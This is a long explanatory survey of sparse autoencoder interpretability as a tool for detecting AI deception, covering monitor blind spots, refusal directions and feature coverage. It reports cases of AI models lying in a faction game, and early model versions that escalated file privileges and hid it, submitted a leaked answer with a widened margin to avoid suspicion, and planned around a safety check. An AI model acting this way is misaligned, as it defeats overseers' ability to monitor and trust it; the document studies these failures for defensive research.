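In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would lie in an adapted party game whose players belong to secret factions. They gave each model an invented record of earlier rounds and the role of the hidden faction's leader. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on. The model would probably lose if it admitted the truth, but it might win if it lied. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, too few to compare the models' rates of lying with any confidence.

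They examined one of these models using Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models with automatically generated feature labels. They checked features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". All four were inactive during most of the lies, while a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions activated reliably. A monitor built from the labels that mention deception or falsehood would therefore have missed most of the lies.

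The researchers then tried to stop Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from lying. They used Goodfire's steering tool to adjust more than 100 features with deception-related labels. The model kept lying about its faction, even with these features at the tool's minimum setting. As a comparison, they turned down a feature for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas. The tool could therefore suppress a topic, but a lie about one's faction doesn't have a topic in the same sense.

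DeLeeuw and colleagues offer two explanations. The automatic labels may be wrong, or strategic deception may come from computations spread over parts of the model that no single feature captures. Their results don't show which is right. The steering result also depends partly on the first finding, because turning off a feature that is already inactive changes little. And if the researchers adjusted the features one at a time, as they seem to have done, the model could have kept lying through another pathway, as in the third row of the earlier table.

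The game also makes it hard to interpret why the features did not activate. The prompt told the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, and bluffing is a normal part of such games. The features may have stayed inactive because the model was playing a role, and they might activate if it lied to a user in earnest. That would make the failure less serious, but a monitor based on these features could still miss any lie that the model treats as part of a game. The researchers call the results preliminary.

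They had more success in a second experiment, where they ignored the labels. They gave Llama models 149 prompts in which the model, acting as a stockbroker, could trade on inside information. When they compared the average feature activations for responses in which the model traded with those in which it refused, the two groups separated visibly in plots. But the features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". These labels describe the subject matter, so the separation may reflect the wording of the prompts or the presence of a trade. The researchers also categorized responses by whether the model traded, not whether it lied about trading. The experiment shows that a dictionary's features can separate two kinds of response, but it provides little evidence about deception.

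### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview system card reports more encouraging cases, in which features with suitable labels fired during actual misconduct. Anthropic examined two internal coding sessions in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid the violation. The company says it has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

In one session, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with greater privileges by inserting it into a configuration file, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. It wrote a comment saying that disabling the code would keep later file comparisons tidy, which is plausible. But features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions fired while the model built and cleaned up the exploit.

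In the other session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the number's accuracy would not look suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that the overly broad search was an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information fired once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion fired as the model chose the margin of error.

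The change within the second session is the best evidence here that the features track something about what the model is doing. A feature that responded only to the general topic would probably have been active throughout. But the model's own text also revealed what it was doing in both sessions. It called its first plan "sneaky", and in the second session it wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". These cases therefore can't show that the features would reveal a cover-up that the text did not. The researchers also knew what had happened when they looked for active features. In a large dictionary, they might well have found a few fitting labels even if those features played no part in the behaviour.

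The monitoring system avoids part of this problem because it starts from a list of concepts. It flagged a session in which a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched for and found files about how its work would be graded. In another session, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired when the model emptied some files instead of deleting them. Someone who read only that label would expect a more serious offence, since a bug had left the model without the deletion tool and emptying the files was a valid solution. Anthropic still thought the session worth examining, because rewarding the model for ignoring what it represents as a restriction could teach it bad habits.

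Another case shows that it is hard to infer intent from a feature's label. An automatic safety check stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed with the check and then planned a way around it, while features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired. Another tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the act of circumventing the check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

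These cases don't show how many cover-ups the monitoring missed. The researchers read transcripts in which a feature fired strongly and found real problems in some of them. To estimate the misses, they would also need to know about problems in transcripts that no feature flagged. Anthropic used similar monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7, a later model.

### Awareness of tests

A model might behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in some tests in its 2025 audit. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's awareness of tests with two methods, neither of which relied on sparse autoencoder features.

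The first was an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe the content of a single activation in words. Anthropic applied it just before the model's replies in simulated conversations designed to test its behaviour, excluding those that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. A turn counted as showing awareness if either the verbalizer's description or the model's own output indicated a test. About 7.6% of turns did, and in most of these the model's output didn't mention a suspected test. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no sign of awareness. In a sample of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, the verbalizer's descriptions showed signs of awareness in only seven (about 0.3%).

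The second method was a linear probe, which Anthropic built by subtracting average activations on ordinary prompts from those on otherwise similar prompts with text identifying them as tests. The probe was noisy, and its readings correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. The verbalizer was probably detecting something about tests, given the large difference between simulated and real sessions. But because the two methods agreed so poorly on the same property, the exact figure of 7.6% deserves little weight.

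Anthropic has also trained verbalizers, which describe a model's activations in words, together with a second network that turns the description back into an activation. The pair scores better the closer this activation is to the original. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic used this method, which it calls a natural language autoencoder, on Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning a test, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario and a safety evaluation. In ten of 16 evaluations, the method found awareness of testing in more than 5% of cases, while the model rarely mentioned it.

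Verbalizer output has also suggested concealment. The Decoder describes a task in which Mythos Preview was not supposed to use macros or Python scripts. It used Python anyway and added a variable to the code stating that it had used no macro. Its written reasoning didn't mention anyone checking the work, but the descriptions of its activations included a marker meant for potential checkers. If those descriptions are accurate, this case is better evidence of hidden intent than the two cover-ups, because the intent did not appear in the written reasoning.

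These descriptions get general topics right about 64% of the time but specific details only 24%, so Anthropic puts more trust in a concept when the descriptions mention it repeatedly across tokens. In one benchmark, automated investigators had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately flawed model. They identified the cause in 12% of runs with the new method, even without access to the training data, and almost never with tools based on sparse autoencoders or with conversation alone. Labelled features are therefore not clearly the best tool for finding such flaws, although 12% is also a low success rate.

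### Refusal and the single direction

Refusal is easier to study than deception, because a model's answer usually shows whether it refused. Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet's response to a request for instructions to make an illegal drug. The reply began with "I", and they asked which features contributed most to "cannot" as the next word. The feature with the highest attribution was a general harm feature, which also fires on text about credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

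This is stronger evidence of a role in refusal than the feature's activation alone would be. But it is a linear estimate on one prompt, and the feature seems to represent harmful content rather than the decision to refuse. When the researchers strengthened a feature for one kind of harmful text, however, the model wrote such text instead of declining. Whether a feature for harmful content leads to refusal or to harmful text depends on what later layers do with it. Researchers have since traced part of that computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

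A month later, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gave a simpler account, in which a chat model's refusals depend on one direction in its activations. The researchers found this direction without a sparse autoencoder, by subtracting one set of average activations from another. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it sharply reduced their refusals of 100 harmful ones. The researchers concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

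This experiment goes further than the steering of Claude 3 Sonnet's secrecy feature because it tested both what the direction can cause and what happens without it. If the direction were only one of two independent routes to refusal, removing it should have left many refusals in place. But the method always returns one direction, since the difference between two averages is a single vector, so we can't use it to determine whether the model uses one direction or several that we have averaged.

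*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds concerned safety, while others arose because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. The directions differed, though those for safety and content policy were more alike than those for the other kinds. Steering with any of them still led to much the same trade-off between refusing requests the model should refuse and refusing requests it should answer. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a core of features common to the different kinds of refusal, along with features specific to each kind that shaped the refusal's style.

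A small calculation shows how a single direction can work so well when there are really several. Suppose the direction for each kind of refusal is the sum of a shared part **s** and a specific part **u**ₖ. Let all these parts have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. The direction for kind *k* and the average of all 11 directions are then

$$\mathbf{r}_k = \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{u}_k \qquad\qquad \bar{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{s} + \frac{1}{11}\sum_{k=1}^{11}\mathbf{u}_k$$

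Any two of the 11 directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart and clearly different. But averaging them shrinks the specific parts relative to the shared part, **s**, because each specific part enters at only an eleventh of its strength while **s** keeps its full strength. The average has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with **s**. A researcher who steered with the average would therefore add almost only **s**, and would see the model refuse in general.

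If the researcher removed the average direction from **r**ₖ, about 67% of its length would remain, most of it from the specific part. This fits the 2026 study's finding that several components of refusal remained after ablation. If later layers cannot produce a refusal without **s**, the refusal rate could fall sharply while much of the model's information about the kind of refusal stays intact. Judged by the refusal rate alone, the single direction would then seem to explain refusal completely.

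*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models, summarises two 2025 studies that revise the single-direction account in other ways. Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal involves cones of directions. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts, so it includes infinitely many directions, each of which can mediate refusal. Counting those directions doesn't tell us how many mechanisms there are. Even perpendicular directions can affect each other through the nonlinear steps in later layers, so the researchers had to account for these effects before they could call two mechanisms distinct.

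Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and a separate direction for refusal at a token after it, and showed by intervention that the two have different effects. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, so probes for harmful intent may work even on requests that the model fails to refuse. The result also suggests that the harm feature in Claude 3 Sonnet may have contributed to "cannot" by representing the danger of the request, while other parts of the model produced the refusal.

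## How much of a model's activations a dictionary accounts for

Researchers who search a dictionary for deception features may miss a kind of lie that the model represents but the dictionary has no feature for. The dictionary may also fail to reconstruct part of an activation, and that part could affect the model's behaviour without showing up in any feature.

A dictionary can lack a feature for a concept and still reconstruct the activity that represents it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify. A reconstruction could therefore preserve the reference to the city even if no single feature stood for it. A dictionary can also fail to reconstruct part of an activation without missing a concept, since that part might be noise.

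### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but most of its features are dead.

| Features | Dead | Working features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Because variance is a squared distance, the typical error could be as large as √0.35, or 59%, of an activation's typical distance from the mean.

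### Which concepts have a feature

To find out which concepts had features, Templeton and colleagues gave the model short prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists would not count, but one for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would barely count.

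Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Since the model could also list the other boroughs, the dictionary must be incomplete.

They then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared whether each concept had a feature with how often its name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a feature, while those that rarely appeared did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, this is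 roughly once in 12 million tokens.

The counts are rough, since a search for "lead" also finds the verb. It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text or in the model's matters, because the two texts were so similar. Training the dictionary on more text about a concept should help if the feature is missing because the concept was rare in the dictionary's training text, but it might not help if the model itself learned the concept only weakly.

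In 10 billion tokens of training data, a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens appears about 830 times, but one that occurs once in a billion appears only about ten times. We would need 830 billion tokens for the rarer concept to appear 830 times. We would also need a larger dictionary, because Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept this rare would get its own feature only in a dictionary with around a billion working features, roughly 80 times as many as their largest one has.

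How rarely something appears in the training text has little to do with how much it matters for safety. Stories about betrayal are common on the web, while examples of an AI model misreporting its own test results may be very rare. In the earlier two-route example, the dictionary would be more likely to have a feature for the familiar kind of lie on route A than for the kind of lie on route B.

Templeton and colleagues think they are quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They have no estimate of how many exist and don't know how they would recognize a complete set. They also wonder whether "all the features" is the right way to frame the goal. Without a total, we can't convert 12 million working features into a percentage of the model's concepts. We can't use the 60% for boroughs as that percentage either, since it describes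 a single category that people write about fairly often.

### Coverage when the right answers are known

Researchers can check a chess model's features against a known list of concepts, because the moves determine what is on each square. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues looked for the single feature that best identified each property of the board. The best dictionaries averaged 0.48 out of 1. Linear probes trained on the same activations scored 0.98, so the information was present and the dictionaries had isolated only some of it. A second test pooled all the features that reliably indicated a property, and the score was 0.85. Much of the board was therefore represented by groups of features, as in the New York City example.

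Researchers can also generate artificial activations from known directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to represent concepts, and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. They gave their autoencoders the correct number of features, both in total and active at once. They counted a direction as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

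When all the directions were equally common, a design called BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The researchers then made some directions much more common than others, as some concepts are in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

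These results fit together partly because the most common 8% of directions in this data account for about 55% of all occurrences, so a dictionary can learn only those and still rebuild much of the variance. Explained variance weights each concept by how often it occurs, unlike a list of concepts, which counts each one once.

The experiment may be harder or easier than the real problem, because its directions are independent while real concepts are often related, and because nobody knows how many concepts a real model fits into each dimension. Because designs differ, 7–9% is also not a general recovery rate. But a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the concepts, even in artificial data built to satisfy the superposition hypothesis. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) finds that in image models, too, the match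 between features and human-annotated concepts depends on how common the concepts are.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while keeping every feature's direction close to a random starting point. These dictionaries still explained about 94% as much variance as ordinary ones. A dictionary can therefore score well on variance explained without learning much about which directions the model uses.

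### Replacing GPT-4's activations

A more direct way to measure what a dictionary misses is to replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and see how much worse the model performs. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained a TopK dictionary with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, using activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the features were dead, which left about 15 million working features, more than Anthropic's dictionary had out of its total of 34 million.

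They then replaced the activations at that layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured the language model's loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. The loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A more common score can be high even for a poor reconstruction, because it compares the rise in loss from using the reconstruction with the much larger rise from setting the whole activation to zero. By this measure, the same dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss.

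Some invented numbers show how both figures can be true. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.00 and its loss with the activation set to zero is 12.00. A dictionary that recovers 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of

$$2.00 + 0.018 \times (12.00 - 2.00) = 2.18$$

Although an increase of 0.18 is small compared with 10, it could mean that the substituted model predicts text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Language models improve slowly as their developers add compute, and going from 2.18 to 2.00 might take ten times as much.

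A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute could still do a great deal, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities. Because the figure is an average over ordinary text, it doesn't show which abilities suffered, and a rare skill could disappear almost completely without changing it much. The researchers also replaced activations at only one layer. An account of the whole model would need reconstructions at many layers, and their errors could build up.

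Replacing a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions might raise its loss partly because later layers receive an unnatural input. One early study found that reconstruction errors raised loss more than random changes of the same size. But later work found no such difference when the random changes moved one real activation towards another. The errors may therefore do no more harm than other realistic changes of that size.

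Variance explained can also hide a loss of ability because it weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, regardless of how that variation affects the model's behavior. Suppose 99% of the variance reflects the topic and wording of a text, and 1% lies along a direction that determines whether the model refuses a request. A dictionary that reconstructed everything except this direction would explain 99% of the variance but lose the information that determines whether the model refuses.

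Real models can show a similar mismatch. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split the activation pattern for a concept into two parts. One part combined a few directions that raise the probability of particular words, and it typically held 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this part for another concept's, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, had this effect in 5% of trials. Nobody seems to have replicated the result, and the experiment doesn't show whether a dictionary's reconstructions would lose the smaller part.

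A dictionary can also use many features for variation in the activations that has little effect on the model's output. Braun and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary that used 593 features for a high-variance direction that affected the output only at the first token. When they trained a dictionary to preserve the model's output as well, it used only two features for that direction.

Variance explained is still useful for comparing similar dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found a regular relationship, at a fixed number of active features, between a dictionary's reconstruction error and the model's loss after substitution. But measuring how much a given error raises the model's loss requires a substitution test.

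### What the reconstruction error contains

If the error consists of concepts that the dictionary has not yet learned, a larger dictionary should eventually recover them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this idea on published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. "Dark matter" is their term for what the dictionaries leave unexplained. They looked for the matrix **B** that best predicts the error from the activation:

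$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \approx \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}$$

Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation gives the error exactly. Predicting the error is still worth trying because errors with different causes have different forms. Suppose two concepts have the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary has a feature only for the first. It reconstructs an activation of (3, 2) as (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 2). The error always keeps the activation's second entry and replaces the first with zero, so a matrix can predict it perfectly.

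The earlier autoencoder for three concepts in a plane had a different kind of error. It rebuilt A and B perfectly when each occurred alone, but rebuilt only half of their sum. A matrix that predicts zero error for A and for B must also predict zero for their sum, so no matrix could predict this error. The error comes from the way the encoder handles concepts that occur together.

Engels and colleagues fitted their predictions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. Overall, they could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. The predictable share varied with the model, layer and dictionary, from 15% to 72% for the vector and mostly between 70% and 95% for its squared length. They also checked that the predictions did more than correct the sparsity penalty's tendency to make reconstructions too short.

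The linear part probably includes many concepts that a larger dictionary could learn, and it shrinks as dictionaries grow. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude with the number of active features held fixed. In some other layers, it fell slightly. Larger and smaller dictionaries also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

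Engels and colleagues tested whether the two parts differed by training a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer concepts that still lack a feature. A slower, more powerful encoder reduced the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor encoder is probably not its main cause.

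When the researchers added each part back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a formula fitted to the results gives the unexplained share of variance for a dictionary with *F* features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports it as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,F^{-0.317}$$

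| Features | Unexplained variance according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 31% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 1 billion | 19% |
| no limit | 18.6% |

Going from a million features to a billion would reduce the unexplained share by only about three percentage points. The extra features might still represent hundreds of millions of rare concepts, since rare concepts contribute little to the variance. But according to this formula, more than half of what a dictionary with 16 thousand features fails to explain would remain unexplained by a dictionary of any size.

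The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 predicts that a 16-million-feature dictionary with 128 active features per token would leave about 23% of the variance unexplained, and that about 18% would remain however many features they added. Allowing more active features per token lowers that 18% but makes the representation less sparse. They suggest that activations might contain something like unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress. In a control experiment on random data, adding features reduced the error far more slowly than it did on real GPT-2 activations.

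Both floors are extrapolations, and the billion-feature figure is for a dictionary far larger than any that Engels and colleagues measured. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a constant in a fitted formula doesn't prove that every method would leave the same error. The results are evidence about what larger dictionaries of the current kind can recover.

A concept may also stay in the error even when training has worked as well as it can. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical study, this can happen if the concept varies widely while each of the dictionary's features is off. With a nested concept, such as "labrador", which is present only when "dog" is, an optimal dictionary with a "dog" feature may instead mix the labrador direction into that feature. Searching the error would therefore not find every missing concept.

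### Curved families of concepts

A new feature may not add a new concept, because some concepts belong to continuous families, such as times of day, that a model may represent as points on a curve such as a circle. A dictionary could represent the circle with a few features, or with many that each cover a short arc. Curves and surfaces are examples of manifolds. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out when manifolds would use up a dictionary's capacity.

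They treat training as a choice of how many features to give each family. Let *p*ᵢ be how often family *i* occurs, *n*ᵢ the number of features it gets, and *L*ᵢ the loss that remains on it. For a dictionary with *N* features, the best allocation solves

$$\min \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every family is a single concept, one feature is enough for each, and the best choice is to cover the *N* most common concepts. This matches what Templeton and colleagues observed with cities and chemical elements. But if a family is a curve, each extra feature may reduce the loss a little further. Because common families count for more in the sum, another feature for a common curve can reduce the loss more than a first feature for a rare concept.

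The outcome depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common family is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on a family falls as *n*^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of families with at least one feature grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller, the number grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many features would cover only five times as many families. In one simulation with a single curved family and otherwise ordinary concepts, a dictionary with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts because nearly all its features went to the curved family.

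Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real dictionaries behave like this, and some of their evidence suggests otherwise. When they trained autoencoders on points on hollow spheres, the loss could keep falling gradually past ten thousand features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could be more or less strongly present, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension. They consider this second case more realistic. Features crowded along curves should also often have nearly identical directions, and few features did in the Gemma 2 dictionaries they checked. Curved families are therefore a reason not to treat the number of features as the number of concepts, but there is little sign yet that they account for most of a language model dictionary.

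### Dictionaries for a single subject

Dictionaries learn features for common concepts first, so researchers can change which features they learn by choosing training text in which different concepts are common. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained roughly 15–20% more variance than general dictionaries of the same size. They also had features for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis, and the linear part of their error was smaller.

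The improvement supports the view that much of the linear error consists of concepts that a general dictionary is too small to include. A dictionary limited to one subject also takes fewer resources to cover a stated range of inputs than a larger general dictionary would. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features its subject requires. That goes beyond their evidence, because some nonlinear error remained and a small linear error doesn't show that every medical concept has a feature.

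The approach also depends on having suitable text. Medical exams supply plenty of questions about known diseases, but someone who wanted a dictionary for deception would first have to collect examples of the relevant kind of deception.

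## Whether a named feature catches every instance of its concept

A dictionary can have a feature for deception that doesn't reliably identify where deception occurs. The feature might fire on text that involves no deception, or fail to fire on text that does. The usual way of labelling features can reveal these false positives but provides almost no information about the false negatives.

### Specificity and sensitivity

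Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{fires}) \qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{concept})$$

In an invented example, someone reads 10,000 passages, finds deception in 100 of them, and compares the results with the activations of a feature labelled "deception".

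| | Deception present | Deception absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Feature silent | 55 | 9,895 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The specificity is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and the sensitivity is 45 out of 100, or 45%. Statisticians call these precision and recall. (In medicine, "specificity" means the share of negative cases that a test correctly passes over, which here would be 99.9%.)

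Researchers label a feature by reading passages on which it fires strongly, so they see only the top row. If they read the 20 strongest passages, they would probably find deception in nearly all of them and accept the label. The 55 missed passages are in the second row, where only about one passage in 180 involves deception, so reading a random sample of that row would turn up few of them. To measure sensitivity, researchers have to collect instances of the concept without using the feature, and those instances have to represent the different ways the concept occurs.

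Sensitivity also depends on the wording of the label. Suppose 48 of the 100 deceptive passages are about betrayal in fiction, including all 45 on which the feature fires. Relabeling the feature "betrayal in fiction" raises its sensitivity from 45% to 94% without changing the feature. Low sensitivity can therefore mean that the feature is unreliable or that its label is too broad.

### Strong and weak activations

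Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 (label unrelated to the text) to 3 (clean fit). The bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Weaker activations also occurred on references to similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments.

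Templeton and colleagues mention several possible reasons for this spread and don't choose between them. The model might use a weak activation to represent low confidence or a loose association with the bridge. Weak activations could also come from interference between overlapping directions, a badly trained dictionary, or a label that slightly misdescribes the feature.

An online critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that most of the feature's activations are of the weaker kind, estimating by eye from the published graph that strong activations make up less than 10% of the total. If so, a typical passage where the feature fires would be unrelated to the bridge by Anthropic's own ratings. The critique argues that a monitor that shut down an AI system whenever a "code error" feature fired would therefore raise too many false alarms, while a higher threshold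 would let some real errors through.

This trade-off could be large. In a hypothetical example, a feature fires strongly 100 times and weakly 900 times, and the concept is present in 95 of the strong activations and 90 of the weak ones. A monitor that responds to every activation has a specificity of 18.5%. Responding only to strong activations raises its specificity to 95%, but it then misses 90 of the 185 real instances on which the feature fires.

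Templeton and colleagues are less worried about weak activations. They report that setting very small ones to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error, and they argue that the largest activations affect behaviour most. If they are right, the critique's 90% may consist largely of activations that have little effect on the model's behaviour. But that would not help someone who needs the monitor to catch instances where the feature fires only weakly.

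The paper has much less evidence about sensitivity. Its only direct check used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is impressive for a dictionary trained without labels on one model's activations, but an encyclopedia's opening sentence about the bridge is one of the easiest possible cases.

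Anthropic's researchers later described a harder test on their Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to each of the same four concepts. The criterion was lenient: a feature passed if it was active on any token of a snippet. References to the Golden Gate Bridge were too rare to give a result. For the other three concepts (brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions), the features were usually inactive even on snippets that the model rated highly relevant. The brain sciences feature did not fire anywhere in a passage about the growth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system, and the tourist attractions feature missed a passage about Angkor Wat.

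Other features in the dictionary responded to more of the relevant snippets, but often at the cost of specificity. The one that responded to the most brain science snippets seemed to represent experimental methods in studies of people. The one success was a feature for the history of tourist attractions, which fired in every snippet rated 9 or 10. The researchers also found features that fired where the original ones did not, such as one that tended to fire on tokens close to the word "brain". They suspect that groups of features represent a broad concept together, though they could not account for every clear instance this way.

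### Feature absorption

A feature sometimes misses instances of its concept because the dictionary has a more specific feature for them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They studied it mostly in Gemma 2 2B, using the task of naming a word's first letter because its answers are unambiguous.

One dictionary had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. But the feature did not fire on the word "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could read its first letter from the same activation. The dictionary's separate feature for "short" did fire.

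The "short" feature represented the word's first letter in place of the main feature. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature did on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. This large effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the "short" feature before ablating it.

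The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **t** the direction for everything else about the word "short". Give both length 1 and make them perpendicular. The activation for "short" is then **s** + **t**, while other words starting with S include **s** but not **t**. A dictionary could represent "short" in either of two ways:

| | Active features on "short" | Reconstruction | Sparsity penalty |
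|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | "starts with S" (**s**) and "short" (**t**) | **s** + **t** | 2λ |
| Absorption | "short" (**s** + **t**) | **s** + **t** | √2 λ ≈ 1.41λ |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption has a smaller penalty because it needs only one active feature, whose direction has length √2. The encoder can keep the "starts with S" feature inactive on this word by using the weights **s** − **t**. Their dot product with **s** is 1, so the feature fires on other S words, but their dot product with **s** + **t** is 0. Training similarly favors absorption in TopK dictionaries, because it frees one of their limited number of active features to represent something else.

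Absorption does not make the reconstruction worse here because "short" always starts with S. If **t** could occur without **s**, the absorbing feature would wrongly add **s** to the reconstruction whenever it did. Chanin and colleagues tested this in artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts were independent, the autoencoder recovered all of them. They then made one concept, present in 5% of activations, occur only together with another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept stopped firing whenever both were present. It missed 5 of every 25 instances, so its sensitivity was 80%. A reader could not have detected these misses from the feature's label or its strongest examples.

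If a dictionary has a separate feature for forged documents, its general deception feature may not activate on forgeries. A monitor that checked only the general feature would then miss them, even though the dictionary represents them well.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. A larger dictionary can therefore add features for rare concepts while making its general features less reliable. Adjusting sparsity didn't solve the problem. Dictionaries with few active features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity, those with many active features tended to have the reverse, and none matched the linear probe.

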